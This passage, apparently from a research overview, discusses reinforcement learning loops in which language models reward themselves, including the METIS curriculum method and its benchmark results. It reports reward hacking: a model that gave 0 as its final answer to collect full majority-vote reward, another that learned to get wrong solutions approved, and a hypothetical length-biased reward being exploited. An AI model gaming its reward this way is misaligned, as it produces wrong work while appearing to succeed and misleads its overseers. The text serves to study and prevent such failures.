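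With enough training, a model can maximise its own reward without solving the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained by majority vote on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a rotating wheel. Because all its attempts agreed, each received the full reward. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small model's answers to competition problems became almost unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero.

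### Why the loop doesn't always fail

Bias doesn't grow in every loop. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether a trait becomes stronger when models train repeatedly on text from their predecessors. Traits rarely grew stronger under supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates that text, and when they did, changing the random seed usually removed the effect. According to the paper, repeated preference training is a greater concern, since each round can reward the trait again. Loops that select data by margin use this kind of training.

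*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, repeated self-rewarding can rapidly reduce a model's dependence on a poor starting point. This can also happen in the invented example, where the loop corrects the length bias when quality varies more than length. The result depends on whether the errors have a common direction. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines this for majority voting, looking at whether the errors across a batch of problems share a component. Unrelated mistakes on different problems can largely cancel in the average update, but a preference for long answers shifts the update in the same direction on every pair.

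A few correct answers can also keep the loop from collapsing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model rewarded by its own evaluations eventually learned to get wrong solutions approved, and its accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Which answers are supplied can matter too. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) selected the wrong self-assigned labels whose correction would most change the training update. Correcting those labels prevented collapse, but the other selection methods it tested did not.

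### Predictions corrected by outcomes

METIS, a method that Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, uses outcomes to correct the model's judgement of difficulty. Before attempting a problem, the model predicts how much its rewards will vary across several attempts. If it makes n attempts with rewards r₁ to rₙ and an average reward of r̄, the observed variance is

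v = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

When an answer is either right or wrong, the variance v equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct attempts. It is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. Problems with high variance are the most useful for this kind of training because the model learns from differences between attempts.

To make its predictions, the model sees three problems from the previous training step with their observed variances. It then rates a pool eight times the size of a training batch, attempts the problems with the highest predictions eight times each, and receives a separate reward for the accuracy of each prediction:

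1 − [4 × (predicted variance − observed variance)]²

If the model predicts a variance of 0.20 and gets five of eight attempts right, the observed variance is 0.23 and the reward is 0.98. If all eight attempts fail, the observed variance is 0 and the reward is 0.36. An answer key or software tests determine the outcome, so a confident but wrong prediction lowers the reward. When a model instead trains on its own preference labels, growing confidence produces larger margins even if the labels are wrong.

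The correction is incomplete because the model attempts only the problems it selects. If it wrongly predicts no variation on a problem, that error may never be corrected. This doesn't seem to have caused serious trouble in practice. Over a full run, the model attempted 82–91% of the available problems, compared with 39–46% for a method that used a separate model to choose them.

To test whether it matters which model makes the predictions, Zheng and colleagues also compared the model in training with a separate copy of the starting model. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model. Sampling problems at random gave 27.6%.

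| Model that predicts the variance | Trained on observed variances | Not trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | 28.8 | 28.4 |
| Separate copy | 27.3 | 26.9 |

Using the model being trained as the predictor added 1.5 points, which supports the argument that the model has useful information about what it finds difficult. Training the predictor on the observed variances added only 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Even without that training, the predictor's prompt included recent outcomes, so none of the four versions relied on self-judgement alone. The method gave no benefit to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which failed to produce a usable prediction 93.5% of the time.

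These benchmarks have known answers, so the gains are evidence against harmful circularity in the choice of problems. They don't show that the method would work with a faulty reward. Suppose a reward model gives every long answer 1 and every short answer 0. If the model being trained writes four long answers and four short ones to a prompt, that prompt has the maximum reward variance, 0.25. The model could predict this variance perfectly, select the prompt first and learn from it to write longer answers.
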